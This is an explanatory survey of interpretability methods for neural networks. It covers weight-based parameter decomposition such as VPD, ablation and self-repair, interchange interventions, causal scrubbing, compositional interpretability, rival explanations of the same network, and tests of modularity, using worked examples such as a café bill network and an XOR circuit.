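The first version to handle every layer of a language model was adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD, which Bushnaq and colleagues published in 2026. It trains the pieces to meet four requirements:

- They must sum to the original weights. A remainder *Δ*, equal to *W* minus the sum of the pieces, makes this exact, and training keeps it small.
- They must be minimal, meaning that as few as possible matter on any one input.
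- They must be mechanistically faithful. On any input, the pieces that matter must produce the original output together with any selection of the others.
- They must be simple. The rank-one form ensures some of this. VPD also penalises a piece that matters on half of all inputs more than two pieces that each matter on a quarter, which encourages training to separate unrelated jobs.

VPD trains a second neural network, the **causal-importance function**, to determine which pieces matter. It takes the original network's activations and gives each piece a number *g* between 0 and 1 at every position in the text. A value of 0 means the function predicts that removing the piece, wholly or partly, would not change the output, and a value of 1 means it predicts that removal would.

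Training tests these predictions by multiplying each piece by

*m* = *g* + (1 − *g*)*r*

where *r* can be any number from 0 to 1. If *g* is 1, then *m* is 1 and the piece stays. If *g* is 0, *m* can take any value from 0, which removes the piece, to 1, which keeps it whole. The network runs with these altered weights, and training adjusts both the pieces and the importance function to bring the output closer to the original. A penalty on high values of *g* prevents the easy solution of marking every piece as important.

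Suppose one piece raises a word's score by 5 and another lowers it by 5. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, so neither would appear important in a test that always removed them together. But removing only one changes the score by 5, so both are important under VPD's requirement.

### A lookup table that explains nothing

Without the requirement that unimportant pieces be removable in any combination, a worthless decomposition can pass. Bushnaq and colleagues describe one. For every training input *x*, make up a component *θₓ* that gives the same output on *x* as the full weights *θ*:

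*f*(*x* | *θₓ*) = *f*(*x* | *θ*)

Suppose each training input *x* has a made-up component that reproduces the network's output on *x*, with importance 1 on *x* and 0 on every other input. One last component, equal to the original weights minus all the made-up ones, has importance 0 everywhere. The components then sum to the original weights, and each training input needs only one of them to reproduce the output perfectly. But they can be made without studying the network's internals. They amount to a lookup table of the training data, and they don't show how the network computes its answers or what it will do on a new input.

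A network with weights (2, 3) could calculate café bills by charging €2 for each coffee and €3 for each cake. Its training data contain one order of a coffee and a cake for €5, and another of a coffee and two cakes for €8. A lookup table could use component A = (5, 0), which charges €5 per coffee and nothing for cakes, for the first order. It could use B = (0, 4), which charges €4 per cake and nothing for coffee, for the second. Subtracting both components from the network's weights leaves a remainder of (−3, −1).

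On the €5 order, A alone gives the right bill, and so do all three components together. The decomposition would therefore pass a test of only these two settings. But B and the remainder are supposedly unimportant on this order, so keeping either one without the other should also give the right bill. The decomposition fails because the bill comes to €9 with A and B, and to €1 with A and the remainder.

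The correct division is (2, 0) for coffee and (0, 3) for cakes. On an order of three coffees, only the coffee component matters, so the bill is €6 whether the cake component is kept, halved or removed.

The same requirement lets explanations of separate inputs combine. Let *S*₁ be the set of components that are important on input *x*₁, let *S*₂ be the set for *x*₂, and write *θ*(*S*) for the sum of the components in a set *S*. Then

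*f*(*x*₁ | *θ*(*S*₁)) ≈ *f*(*x*₁ | *θ*(*S*₁ ∪ *S*₂)) and *f*(*x*₂ | *θ*(*S*₂)) ≈ *f*(*x*₂ | *θ*(*S*₁ ∪ *S*₂))

where *S*₁ ∪ *S*₂ contains every component that is in either set. This holds because any component in *S*₂ but not in *S*₁ is unimportant on *x*₁, so adding it shouldn't change the output there. In the café, the coffee component explains an order of three coffees and the cake component explains an order of one cake. Together they bill both orders correctly. Combining the lookup table's A and B gives weights of (5, 4), which bill the two training orders at €9 and €13.

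This is a rule for combining explanations. In principle, researchers could start by explaining the model's behaviour on single inputs, combine those explanations into an account of how it closes brackets or chooses pronouns, and continue until they had covered the whole network. The rule applies only to inputs on which the importance values are right, so researchers still need coverage of the inputs.

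### Searching for the worst removal

With 10,000 pieces, there are more than 10²⁹⁰⁰ ways to keep or remove the unimportant ones on a typical input, even without counting partial removals. SPD tries random values of *r*, which are meant to represent the rest but rarely come near the worst case. Suppose 100 unimportant pieces each shift a word's score by 0.1, half of them upwards and half downwards. Random removals usually move the score by a few tenths because the shifts mostly cancel, but removing all the downward pieces and none of the upward ones raises it by 5.

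VPD therefore also searches for harmful values of *r*. At each step, it calculates how a small change in each *r* would affect the output, then moves the values in the direction that takes the output further from the original. Bushnaq and colleagues found that without such a search during training, an adversary could find removals that made the output worse than random guessing.

In one of their examples, the model gives a closing angle bracket a probability of 55% after the text "< u , v". Removing certain second-layer attention pieces from the original model reduces this to 1.5%, so those pieces are clearly needed. The researchers also built a cut-down version of the model for this one prediction. When they removed the same pieces from it, the probability stayed near 100% if the unimportant pieces were absent, but fell to 2% if the unimportant pieces were set to adversarially chosen strengths.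 The gentler test, with the unimportant pieces absent, would have led them to conclude that the removed pieces played no part.

However, an unrestricted adversary is too strict a test. In a network with superposition, inactive computations each contribute a little interference, much like the 100 pieces above. This interference normally cancels out, and most people would say that the network isn't using those computations. An adversary could choose removals that stop the interference from cancelling, which would make a decomposition fail even though researchers would want to accept it. When Bushnaq and colleagues evaluate a decomposition, they therefore make the adversary use the same removals on a whole batch of texts, so that it has to find systematic faults instead of exploiting chance interference in one text.

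### What VPD found in a small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a model with four layers and 67 million parameters, far smaller than current systems. VPD divided the model's 24 weight matrices into pieces, about 10,000 of which were meaningfully important at least some of the time. On average, 205 of these mattered at each position in a text.

Many of the pieces have recognisable jobs. One is active on "and", "or" and "but", and another on words that give a position in time. *Paper Summary*, from Goodfire, the interpretability company behind the work, describes how the model continues "the princess lost" with "her" instead of "his". One group of pieces uses attention to carry forward the information that the princess is female, and another makes object pronouns such as "her" more likely after "lost". The researchers consider such accounts incomplete because the accounts trace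 how strongly pieces influence one another but not what the pieces compute together.

The important pieces also leave out some of what the model does. When only those pieces remained, the prediction error rose from 2.71 to between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on the cut-off for importance. The original model's error had already fallen to that range after 8 to 12% of its training. Someone who checks only the important pieces is therefore checking a weaker model.

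VPD avoided feature splitting. The number of pieces it used stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 when the researchers raised the maximum eightfold. For the same number of active units, it also reproduced the MLPs' contribution with a smaller rise in error than standard transcoders. That advantage disappeared when the transcoders were trained on the same objective as VPD, although VPD was more robust to changes in test conditions.

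Standard transcoders were more consistent than VPD. When the researchers repeated VPD from different random starting points, the best-matching directions in two runs had an average similarity of about 0.5, where 1 means identical and untrained pieces score about 0.13. Standard transcoders scored 0.81 or 0.61, depending on the type. Bushnaq and colleagues doubt that a network has a single correct decomposition and suggest that many different ones may be equally faithful.

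The researchers also edited the model by hand. They chose a piece that is active on the first character of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)", but not on colons elsewhere. They changed the direction in which this piece writes, and the model then completed emoticons with an "o", as in the surprised face ":o". The edit worked as predicted, which is good evidence that they had understood the piece. However, conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples produced the same change with fewer side effects, and the researchers say they picked a favourable case.

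### How much robustness is enough

To measure how far removals change the model's output, Bushnaq and colleagues use the **Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence**, which compares two sets of probabilities. If the original model gives each possible next word *w* the probability *P*(*w*) and the altered model gives it *Q*(*w*), the divergence is

*D*(*P* ‖ *Q*) = Σ *P*(*w*) ln(*P*(*w*) / *Q*(*w*))

summed over all words. It is zero when the two models agree exactly. If the original gives "tea" and "coffee" 50% each and the altered model gives them 90% and 10%, it is 0.51. It grows without limit as the altered model gives less and less probability to words that the original considers likely.

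| Steps in the adversary's search | KL divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

If the original model were certain of the next word, a divergence of 0.83 would mean that the altered model gave that word a probability of 44%. Guessing at random among the model's 50,277 words and word fragments would give a divergence of at most 10.8. So after 160 steps, the adversary has made the model far worse than random guessing by altering only pieces that the importance function marked as unimportant.

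The composition rule for explanations requires adding or removing such pieces freely, but the table shows that this is not generally safe. Bushnaq and colleagues write that they don't know how much robustness explanations need in order to combine, and that they have no fully satisfying answer to how much would be too much. As a practical standard, they suggest that the decomposition should withstand the removals researchers are likely to make, on the inputs those researchers care about.

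This seems reasonable for editing, where a researcher can test the edited model before using it. It is weaker support for a claim that the model never does something. An adversary's removals never occur in the unmodified network, which runs with every piece at full strength. But they show that the supposedly unimportant pieces could have large effects together, and that their combined effect stays small on ordinary text only because they offset each other. Anyone who ignores those pieces is assuming that they will also offset each other on unusual inputs.

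### Decomposing only part of what a network does

*Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, July 2026) introduced a version that needs less compute, for researchers who want to understand how a network handles only certain inputs. Targeted decomposition finds rank-one pieces for those inputs and leaves the rest of each matrix in one catch-all component. On the chosen inputs, an adversary weakens or removes the catch-all, so the pieces have to reproduce the network's behaviour on their own. On ordinary text, the catch-all stays at full strength, and a penalty discourages the pieces from being active unless the network uses them.

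The method was also applied to the same four-layer model to extract the pieces that process CSS, the code that controls how web pages look. It found 1,638 pieces, using about 7% of the computation the full decomposition needed. A model made only of these pieces stayed fairly close to the original on CSS, with a KL divergence of about 0.6, but diverged by at least 2 on every other language.

Vigouroux and Sharkey then studied a 12-layer model that had memorised the endings of two conventional lines of Python, "import numpy as np" and "import pandas as pd". They found two pairs of pieces, each with one piece specific to each phrase, and swapped the output directions of the pieces within each pair. The model then completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", while its predictions on other text hardly changed. Training had never optimised for swaps, so this result is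 stronger evidence of faithfulness than an accurate reconstruction would be.

The drawback is that no evaluator examines the catch-all, which contains everything that the chosen inputs don't use. It may also contain some of what they do use. If a network performs a task in two redundant ways, the pieces may capture only one and leave the other in the catch-all. Vigouroux and Sharkey acknowledge this risk, which also applies to full decompositions.

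### Larger models

*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, September 2026) reports decompositions of single weight matrices from much larger models, including Qwen-3-8B, which has about 8 billion parameters. The method combines the weights with a sparse dictionary. Each rank-one piece switches on when a particular pattern is present in the activations. The pieces are trained to reproduce the output of their own matrix instead of the whole network's final output, which makes training easier in deep models.

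Cao and colleagues tested whether each piece had a coherent function by showing a language model four texts on which the piece was active and one on which a different piece was active, then asking it to find the odd one out. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. For the Qwen matrix, accuracy was 57% with their pieces and 22% with pieces from VPD. It was 60% with a transcoder that they reinterpreted as a parameter decomposition, which suggests that the two families of methods are more similar than their developers' arguments imply. Cao and colleagues also decomposed all 72 matrices of GPT-2 small into more than 440,000 pieces.

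They achieved this partly by dropping VPD's requirements that the pieces sum to the original weights and that unimportant pieces be removable in any combination. In their experiments, training for these had mixed or harmful effects. The pieces may still be useful for finding and editing mechanisms, and removing selected ones from the Qwen matrix affected the intended patterns much more specifically than removing random ones did. But removability in any combination excludes the lookup table and allows explanations of separate inputs to be combined. So far, researchers have trained for it across a whole language model only at a scale of tens of millions of parameters, and even there a determined search can find combinations for which it fails.

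## Testing whether a part does what is claimed

After researchers have divided a network into parts and labelled them, somebody has to check the labels. A label such as "this head supplies the name of the person who gets the drink" is a hypothesis, which an evaluator can test by changing numbers inside the network and running it again.

### Removing a part

An ablation test removes a part of the network and measures how the score for the correct answer changes on inputs where the part is supposed to matter. A language model gives every possible next word a score, called a logit, before converting the scores into probabilities. If the correct answer's score falls, the part contributed on those inputs, but the test doesn't show what it contributed. For example, removing a head that supplies a name could lower the score as much as removing a head that only signals that a name is needed.

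The result also depends on what replaces the part's activations. Replacing them with zeros can put the network into a state that no input would produce. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found that zeroing a head could raise the score of a word that the head was supporting. This can happen because the network rescales its activations to a standard size before computing the final scores, so removing one contribution enlarges the others. Many researchers therefore prefer **resample ablation**, which gives the part the activations it had on an unrelated text, because these are at least values that the part really produces.

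### When either of two parts is enough

Suppose a filter has to block messages that contain a bank card number. Two of its parts, A and B, each detect card numbers, and the filter blocks a message if A or B is on. Half of the test messages contain a card number, and both parts are on for exactly those messages.

| Experiment | Messages with a card number | Messages without one | Correct overall |
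|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | Blocks all | Blocks none | 100% |
| A set to zero | Blocks all | Blocks none | 100% |
| B set to zero | Blocks all | Blocks none | 100% |
| Both set to zero | Blocks none | Blocks none | 50% |
| A given its value from a random message | Blocks all | Blocks half | 75% |

One evaluator removes A, another removes B, and each correctly reports that nothing changed. Removing both lowers the filter's performance by 50 percentage points, so the filter needs at least one of them, and the whole effect is an interaction between the two removals.

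Removing parts in pairs would expose this case but miss a filter with three such detectors, and a real network has too many combinations to test them all. Measuring each part more carefully in the intact network does not help either. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proved that a completely dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant part in its activation, its influence on the output and the effect of removing it alone.

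As the last row of the table shows, resampling can detect a part that zeroing misses. If A receives an "on" from another message, the filter blocks a message it should let through. But this works well only because half of the messages turn A on. If 1% did, the filter would make this mistake on only about 1% of messages. Language models are closer to the 1% case. A head's output on a random text seldom supports the word that is correct in the text under test, so resampling the head is much like removing it.

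### Backups and counterweights in language models

Kevin Wang and colleagues found something like the two-detector filter in GPT-2 small in 2022. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Three attention heads play a large part in supplying the name. Yet Gong and colleagues report that removing all three changes the 2.57 gap between the scores of the right and wrong names by only 0.28, because eight other heads make up for most of the loss. Removing all eleven heads does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

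McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) reported the same behaviour in a model with 7 billion parameters in *The Hydra Effect*. They removed whole attention layers while the model completed 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport a player was known for. For each layer they compared two quantities. The **direct effect** is what the layer adds to the answer's score if everything else stays fixed. The **total effect** is how much the score changes when the layer is removed and later layers can respond.

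For most layers and prompts, the total effect of removing a layer was smaller than what the layer had added to the score. One would expect it to be at least as large, because removing a layer also deprives later layers of information they need. Changes elsewhere in the network made up for part of the loss. This compensation was strongest for the middle layers, where it restored about 70% of the lost score, so removing a layer that added 1 to the score would lower the score by only about 0.3.

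Dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of the network, can't be the general explanation, because DeepMind trained the model in the 2023 study without it. Wang and colleagues had suspected dropout because it could train the remaining parts to compensate for those switched off.

Rushing and Nanda then examined single heads on ordinary text, in several families of models. They found self-repair in many later layers, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from word to word. Sometimes the rest of the network overcompensated, so removing a head that supported the right word raised that word's score. The rescaling step accounted for roughly 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat this figure as a rough indication. Because repair is usually partial, they still expect ablation to find most of the important parts, though it may misjudge borderline ones.

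A simpler mechanism can produce the measurements called "repair" without any backup taking over for the damaged part. Suppose one head adds 1 to a word's score and a later neuron always subtracts 0.7 times whatever that head adds, leaving a net contribution of 0.3. Removing the head also ends the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3 instead of 1.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that such **counterweights** explain what others have called self-repair. They studied four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judging whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the signal for the verdict. The researchers turned this signal down in steps until it was reversed, rather than simply deleting it. This can distinguish a backup, which would respond only once the signal fell far enough, from a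 counterweight, which would respond in proportion from the start.

The researchers tested 81 later neurons and other directions, and 68 responded reliably. Of those, 52 acted as counterweights and 16 reinforced the signal. Straight lines fitted at three signal strengths predicted the responses at two others, typically to within 9% of the responses' range. In GPT-2 small's name task, seven of the ten heads that the experiment could reach also followed a straight line, and all seven were counterweights. This is good evidence that much apparent repair is already happening in the intact network. However, the 52-to-16 split may not be typical, because the researchers picked directions associated with words for truth and falsity. The lines also stopped predicting the responses when the signal was pushed beyond full reversal.

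If a part has a backup, a small ablation effect means that removing the part won't remove the ability. If it has a counterweight, the small effect is the part's true net contribution, and an evaluator who looks only at what the part itself adds to the score will overestimate that contribution.

Gong and colleagues look for backups by removing a known set of parts and measuring each remaining part again. A part's score is the effect of removing it when the known set is already gone, minus the effect of removing it when the set is in place. In the card filter, B would score 50 − 0 = 50 points with A in the known set. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the method rated 0.94 at separating the eight backup heads from the others on GPT-2 small's name task. The best method that measured only the intact model rated 0.67. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage lowered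 the rating to about 0.40, so the result depended on which heads were removed, not just on how much damage their removal did. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for a vision model.

This test takes only a few runs per candidate, instead of one for every combination. But the evaluator must already know which set to remove, unlike the adversary in VPD, which searches for harmful combinations.

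### Swapping values between inputs

Ablation can show that a part matters, but an evaluator usually wants to know what information the part carries. An **interchange intervention** tests this by replacing the part's value with the value it had on a different, carefully chosen input.

Suppose a network is given four coloured cards and must output whether the answer to "Do the first two match?" is the same as the answer to "Do the last two match?" A researcher claims that a group of neurons, *V*, holds the answer to the first question. The evaluator starts with red, red, blue, green. The first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the network correctly outputs "no".

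The evaluator then runs the network on red, blue, green, green, records the value of *V*, and puts that value into a new run on the original cards. If the claim is right, the network will now act as if neither pair matched, and its output will change to "yes".

A second swap, copying *V* from green, green, blue, blue, should leave the output unchanged, because the first pair matches there as it does in the original cards. If *V* held only the colour of the first card, the network would compare a green first card with a red second one and change its answer. The evaluator needs both swaps to tell these possibilities apart.

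A general version compares the network *N* with a proposed algorithm *A*. Let *b* be the original input, *s* the input that supplies the new value, and *v* the algorithm's variable that supposedly corresponds to *V*. The claim predicts that

*N*(*b*, with *V* set to its value on *s*) = *A*(*b*, with *v* set to its value on *s*)

If this holds for every such swap, including swaps of several variables at once, the algorithm is a **causal abstraction** of the network on those inputs, meaning that it is simpler but responds to interventions in the same way. Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed this approach for neural networks, starting in 2021. In practice, researchers test a sample of swaps and report the interchange intervention accuracy, the share of sampled swaps on which the network and the algorithm agree.

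A high score is stronger evidence than a large ablation effect because it supports a claim about what information *V* holds. A low score is harder to interpret because the network may store a second copy of the first pair's answer elsewhere. Changing *V* alone may then have no effect, even if the description of *V* is correct.

### Scrambling everything that shouldn't matter

In 2022, Lawrence Chan and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research introduced causal scrubbing, which tests a whole hypothesis at once. The hypothesis must state which parts matter for a behaviour and which features of the input each part depends on. The evaluator then replaces every part's value with its value on another input, chosen at random from those that are equivalent for that part under the hypothesis.

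In the card task, *V* might get its value from any deal whose first pair has the same answer as in the original deal. *W*, a second group of neurons that supposedly answers the question about the last pair, gets its value from another deal with the same answer for that pair. Parts that are irrelevant under the hypothesis get values from any deal at all. The full procedure works backwards from the output, replacing values in the same way in the parts that feed *V* and *W*. If the hypothesis is right, the network should still answer correctly, even though its values come from many different deals.

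The usual score is the fraction of the network's performance that survives:

recovered performance = (*E*_shuffled − *E*_scrubbed) / (*E*_shuffled − *E*_original)

Here each *E* is an average error. The shuffled error is the error after randomly assigning the network's ordinary outputs to the wrong inputs. For the card-number filter, take the hypothesis that A alone produces the behaviour and B is irrelevant. The original error is 0 and the shuffled error is 50%. Giving B values from random messages produces an error of 25%, so the hypothesis recovers only half of the performance. The scrubbing result is therefore evidence against the hypothesis, which would have passed if the evaluator had set B to zero instead.

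A pass shows that the information left out of the hypothesis makes little difference on average, for the inputs and behaviour tested. A high average can hide a rare failure. A vague hypothesis can also pass easily. If a researcher claims that every part depends on the entire input, only an identical input counts as equivalent, so scrubbing changes nothing and the hypothesis scores 100%. The evaluator therefore has to consider both the score and how much the hypothesis allowed the test to scramble.

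### Making structure and behaviour agree

These tests start from a proposed part and label, but they don't specify what conditions a complete set of labels must meet to explain the network. Gauderis and colleagues address this question in their framework of **compositional interpretability**.

They treat a network as a diagram of parts and connections, together with the function that each part computes. An explanation can come from either of these. A structural reading assigns a description to a part according to its place in the diagram, and a behavioural reading assigns one according to what the part does when it runs. The framework requires the two to agree. For every part *f*,

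*S*(*f*) = *B*(⟦*f*⟧)

where *S* is the structural reading, *B* is the behavioural reading, and ⟦*f*⟧ is the function that *f* computes. Someone who relied on behaviour alone might give the same explanation for two networks that reach the same answers by different methods. Someone who relied on structure alone might label a part by its position and never find out that it does something else.

Agreement is easier to arrange when a model's designer chose its parts. *Towards a Comparative Framework for Compositional AI Models* (Duneau, 2025) studies models that contain a learned component for each word and connect these components according to the grammar of the text. The diagram of components and connections exists before training starts, whereas researchers have to discover it in an ordinary language model.

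Agreement alone is also too easy, because "a mathematical function" correctly describes every part in both readings. The framework's requirement that one can rebuild each part from its description, within a tolerance, rules this out:

*d*(⟦*f*⟧, *R*(*S*(*f*))) ≤ *ε*

*R* turns the description back into a working part, *d* measures how far the rebuilt part differs from the original, and *ε* is the largest difference the evaluator will accept.

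Suppose a part converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, which means multiplying by 1.8 and adding 32. The description "doubles the number and adds 30" gives 70 instead of 68 at 20 °C. Between 0 and 20 °C it is never off by more than 2 degrees, so it passes with a tolerance of 2. At 40 °C it gives 110 instead of 104 and fails. A verdict on a part should therefore include both the tolerance and the range of inputs.

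Because the requirement applies to each part, it would reject the transcoders that reproduced a model's outputs only by correcting one another's mistakes.

Among explanations that are faithful enough, Gauderis and colleagues prefer the shortest. Their example is a small classifier that turns 64 input features into scores for two animals and two colours. They count 8 bits for each weight and 16 for each part or connection in a diagram of the classifier. A diagram with a single block takes 2,096 bits. One with separate parts for animals and colours, in which the colour part also receives input from the animal pathway, takes 1,824. Removing that connection reduces the total to 1,744 and lets an evaluator check the colour part on its own.

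A shorter diagram could have parts that are harder for people to understand. The framework requires the saving in length to outweigh this extra difficulty, but nobody has an objective way to measure the difficulty in bits. The framework is so far mainly theoretical. The classifier is an illustration, not an experiment on a trained language model, and the paper leaves testing descriptions and finding practical ways to optimise both faithfulness and length for future work. Its contribution for now is to define precisely what local verdicts should establish before anyone combines them.

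### Many explanations that pass

More than one explanation may meet even a precise standard. For example, a tiny network has to compute XOR, which means outputting 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Its first neuron adds the inputs. Its second neuron doubles that sum and subtracts 1, replacing a negative result with zero.

| Inputs | First neuron | Second neuron | Output (3 × first − 2 × second) |
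|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

One researcher counts any value above zero in the first neuron as "on", which makes it an OR gate. She counts only the value 3 in the second neuron as "on", which makes it an AND gate. The network then computes "OR but not AND", which is XOR. Another researcher chooses cutoffs that make the first neuron the AND gate and the second the OR gate. His account fits every row of the table equally well.

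An interchange intervention can distinguish the two accounts. The network is run on 0, 0, but the first neuron is set to 2, its value on 1, 1. The output is 6, which counts as a yes because it is above 0.5. This agrees with the first account, in which OR is now on and AND is off. The second account predicts a no, because it has AND on and OR off.

However, swaps don't always rule out all but one explanation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* describes an exhaustive search of a network trained on XOR, with two hidden layers of three neurons each. The search found 85 circuits that reproduced the network's answers perfectly, with an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each. The researchers also tested two candidate algorithms with interchange interventions. Both passed perfectly, and they could be matched to the network's neurons in a total of 159 ways.

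As the width of the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic functions at once reduced the number, up to about four functions, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. Language models perform far more tasks, so these counts can't simply be extrapolated to them. But the researchers also found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a bigger network that told handwritten zeros from ones, so the problem also occurs in networks with more than six hidden neurons.

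In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) found a more general problem with causal abstraction. Before swapping anything, a researcher has to specify an alignment map between the algorithm's variables and the network's activations. The simplest map assigns each variable its own neurons. A linear map can also use directions that span many neurons, and a non-linear map can rearrange the activations in more complicated ways. Researchers usually train the map so that the network agrees with the algorithm on as many swaps as possible.

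Sutter and colleagues proved that if the map can be arbitrarily complicated, any algorithm that solves a task is a causal abstraction of any network that solves it, under fairly mild conditions. The main conditions are that every layer preserves all the information about the input and that its activations can be set to produce any possible output. A complicated enough map can then perform the computation that the researcher attributes to the network. Roughly speaking, it recovers the input from the activations, computes the algorithm's answer after the swap, and finds new activations that make the network give that answer.

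Their experiments show that this can happen in practice. They used sentences in which one person gives something to another, and an algorithm that depends only on the order of the names. With a powerful non-linear map, they reached 100% interchange accuracy on untrained language models with random weights. A local evaluator who looked only at that score would have certified that a network implemented the algorithm, even though the network couldn't perform the task.

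### What an evaluator can still conclude

The most common response is to restrict the type of map, usually to linear maps. In the same experiments, the accuracy of linear maps rose over training roughly in step with the model's own ability, and came close to perfect only in the fully trained model. Passing the test with a linear map is therefore much more informative. But the result then depends on an assumption about how networks store information, because a failure could mean that the information is absent or that it is stored in a non-linear form. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model itself on the task, which suggests that even they can learn part of the answer.

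An evaluator can guard against this by running the same test on an untrained copy of the network and by testing on new kinds of input. When Sutter and colleagues trained the map on one set of names and tested it on another, its accuracy was low, which showed that it had memorised instead of finding a general mechanism. Ayonrinde and Jaburi likewise say that one of the most important reasons to prefer an explanation is that it succeeds on data the researcher didn't have when forming it.

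Others would choose the simplest explanation that passes. But Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish three kinds of simplicity: how few things an explanation posits, how short its description is, and how short a program could generate it. These can rank the same explanations differently. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* reports that choosing the smallest circuits did not single out one explanation, and questions whether one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation. Under a simplicity rule, the evaluator compares an explanation only with the alternatives tried so far, so the verdict may change when somebody finds a simpler one. The verdict is also no evidence that the network lacks the mechanisms described by the more complex explanations.

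An evaluator can also accept several explanations. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which describe motion in terms of different quantities and make identical predictions. If an evaluator only needs to know what a particular edit will do, any explanation that predicts the result is good enough. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues defended interchange methods partly on these grounds in 2024, after critics had warned that a swap can activate a pathway that is dormant in ordinary use. The verdict then covers only the kinds of prediction and intervention that the evaluator has tested, not whether the explanation describes the network's only mechanism.

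This is reasonable for a single evaluator but causes problems when several divide the work. In the small XOR network, suppose one evaluator follows the first account and confirms that the first neuron is an OR gate, while another follows the second account and confirms that the second neuron is an OR gate. Each label belongs to an account that fits all four rows of the table. Together, however, the labels describe a network with two OR gates and no AND gate, which could not tell 0, 1 from 1, 1 and so could not compute XOR. Evaluators can tolerate rival explanations, but they have to agree on one before they combine their verdicts.

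## How separable trained networks are

Evaluators who agree on how to divide a network can share out the work only if its parts function largely on their own. Engineers can design such a near-decomposable system, but only measurement can show whether ordinary training produces one. Researchers have measured whether networks handle new combinations of familiar elements and, separately, whether their weights divide into **modules**, groups that each do one job and can be removed without disturbing the rest.

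### New combinations and separate modules

The philosopher Gareth Evans imagined a language with ten names and ten verbs, which allows 100 sentences such as "Ann runs". One speaker knows the 20 words and a rule for combining them, while another has memorised all 100 sentences separately. *From Frege to ChatGPT* (Russin, Williams and colleagues, 2024) explains that the two speakers can produce the same sentences. To tell them apart, Evans proposed teaching a speaker a new name in one sentence, "Zoe runs", and checking whether the speaker also understands "Zoe sings". A speaker who understands it probably has some rule for combining words, but may not store the rule and the words in separate places.

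Conversely, a system can have cleanly separate parts and still fail on a new combination. *Break It Down* (Lepori, Serre and Pavlick, 2023) gives the example of a program with separate components for colour and shape, which might still label a blue circle red because it assigns blue a very low probability.

In *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks for compositionality*, Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues (2026) tested how small networks handle new combinations. The networks had been trained on a great many puzzles, each with its own made-up language. A puzzle gives 14 examples of phrases translated into sequences of colours, and the network has to translate new phrases. Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni had presented such training as evidence that a standard neural network can learn to combine elements systematically. On the standard test, the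 transformer translated 95.2% of new phrases correctly.

The researchers then gave the transformer examples of two rules. Rule *f* translates the words on either side of it in reverse order, and rule *g* keeps their order. When a phrase used *f*, then *g*, then *f* again, the transformer got every translation wrong. But when asked separately for the inner part and for the outer step with the inner part's correct answer filled in, it got both right 98.8% of the time. When the phrase used *g*, then *f*, then *g*, it got both steps right every time but translated only 2.6% of the whole phrases correctly. It made no mistakes on phrases of the same length that used *f* three times, so length was not the problem. An evaluator who checked the two steps separately would have approved almost all of the phrases that mixed the rules.

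Willkomm and colleagues didn't examine the networks' internals, so the networks may have separate modules for *f* and *g* but be unable to chain them, or they may have no such modules. The networks were also small and trained only on puzzles of this kind, so the result doesn't show that large language models fail in the same way.

### Isolating half of a rule

Lepori and colleagues examined the internals of networks they had trained to pick the odd one out of four pictures. The other three pictures followed a rule such as "one shape is inside the other and touches it". This rule consists of two subroutines, one for "inside" and one for "contact". A network could compute them separately and combine the answers, or it could learn a single template for pictures that satisfy both.

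After training, the researchers froze the weights and learned a **mask**, which is a set of on/off switches for individual weights. They trained the mask to leave on a small subnetwork that could judge "inside" regardless of "contact". They then ran two tests:

- In the isolation test, only the subnetwork remains. It should do better on questions that depend on "inside" than on those that depend on "contact".
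- In the removal test, the subnetwork is missing and everything else remains. The network should now do worse on "inside" than on "contact". If it had learned a single template, both should suffer equally.

The study tested two image networks, ResNet50 and a wider version of it, and a small language model, BERT-Small, which had to judge grammatical agreement, such as between a subject and its verb. There were 16 combinations of network, rule and subroutine. The isolation test was statistically significant in all 16, but the removal test was significant in only 8. In ResNet50, both subroutines were separable for the rule about "inside" and the number of shapes. Only "contact" was separable for the rule about "number" and "contact", and neither subroutine was separable for the rule about "inside" and "contact".

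In a control experiment, the researchers could learn masks that isolated one subroutine even in networks with random weights, so the isolation test is weak evidence. A mask has millions of switches, and a search over them can assemble a subnetwork that the full network never uses. Removing these subnetworks did not have the selective effect expected of a module. In the random ResNet50s, it reduced accuracy to chance on everything.

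Results also varied with architecture and pretraining. A vision transformer did not reach the required 90% accuracy on any of the picture rules, so the study could not test how such a network would divide them. BERT-Small showed separable subroutines more reliably when it started from weights pretrained on general text, whereas pretraining ResNet50 on the puzzle pictures did not clearly help. The language result is mildly encouraging, since today's language models are all pretrained. But BERT-Small has only four layers, and the researchers had to specify the subroutines before they could look for them.

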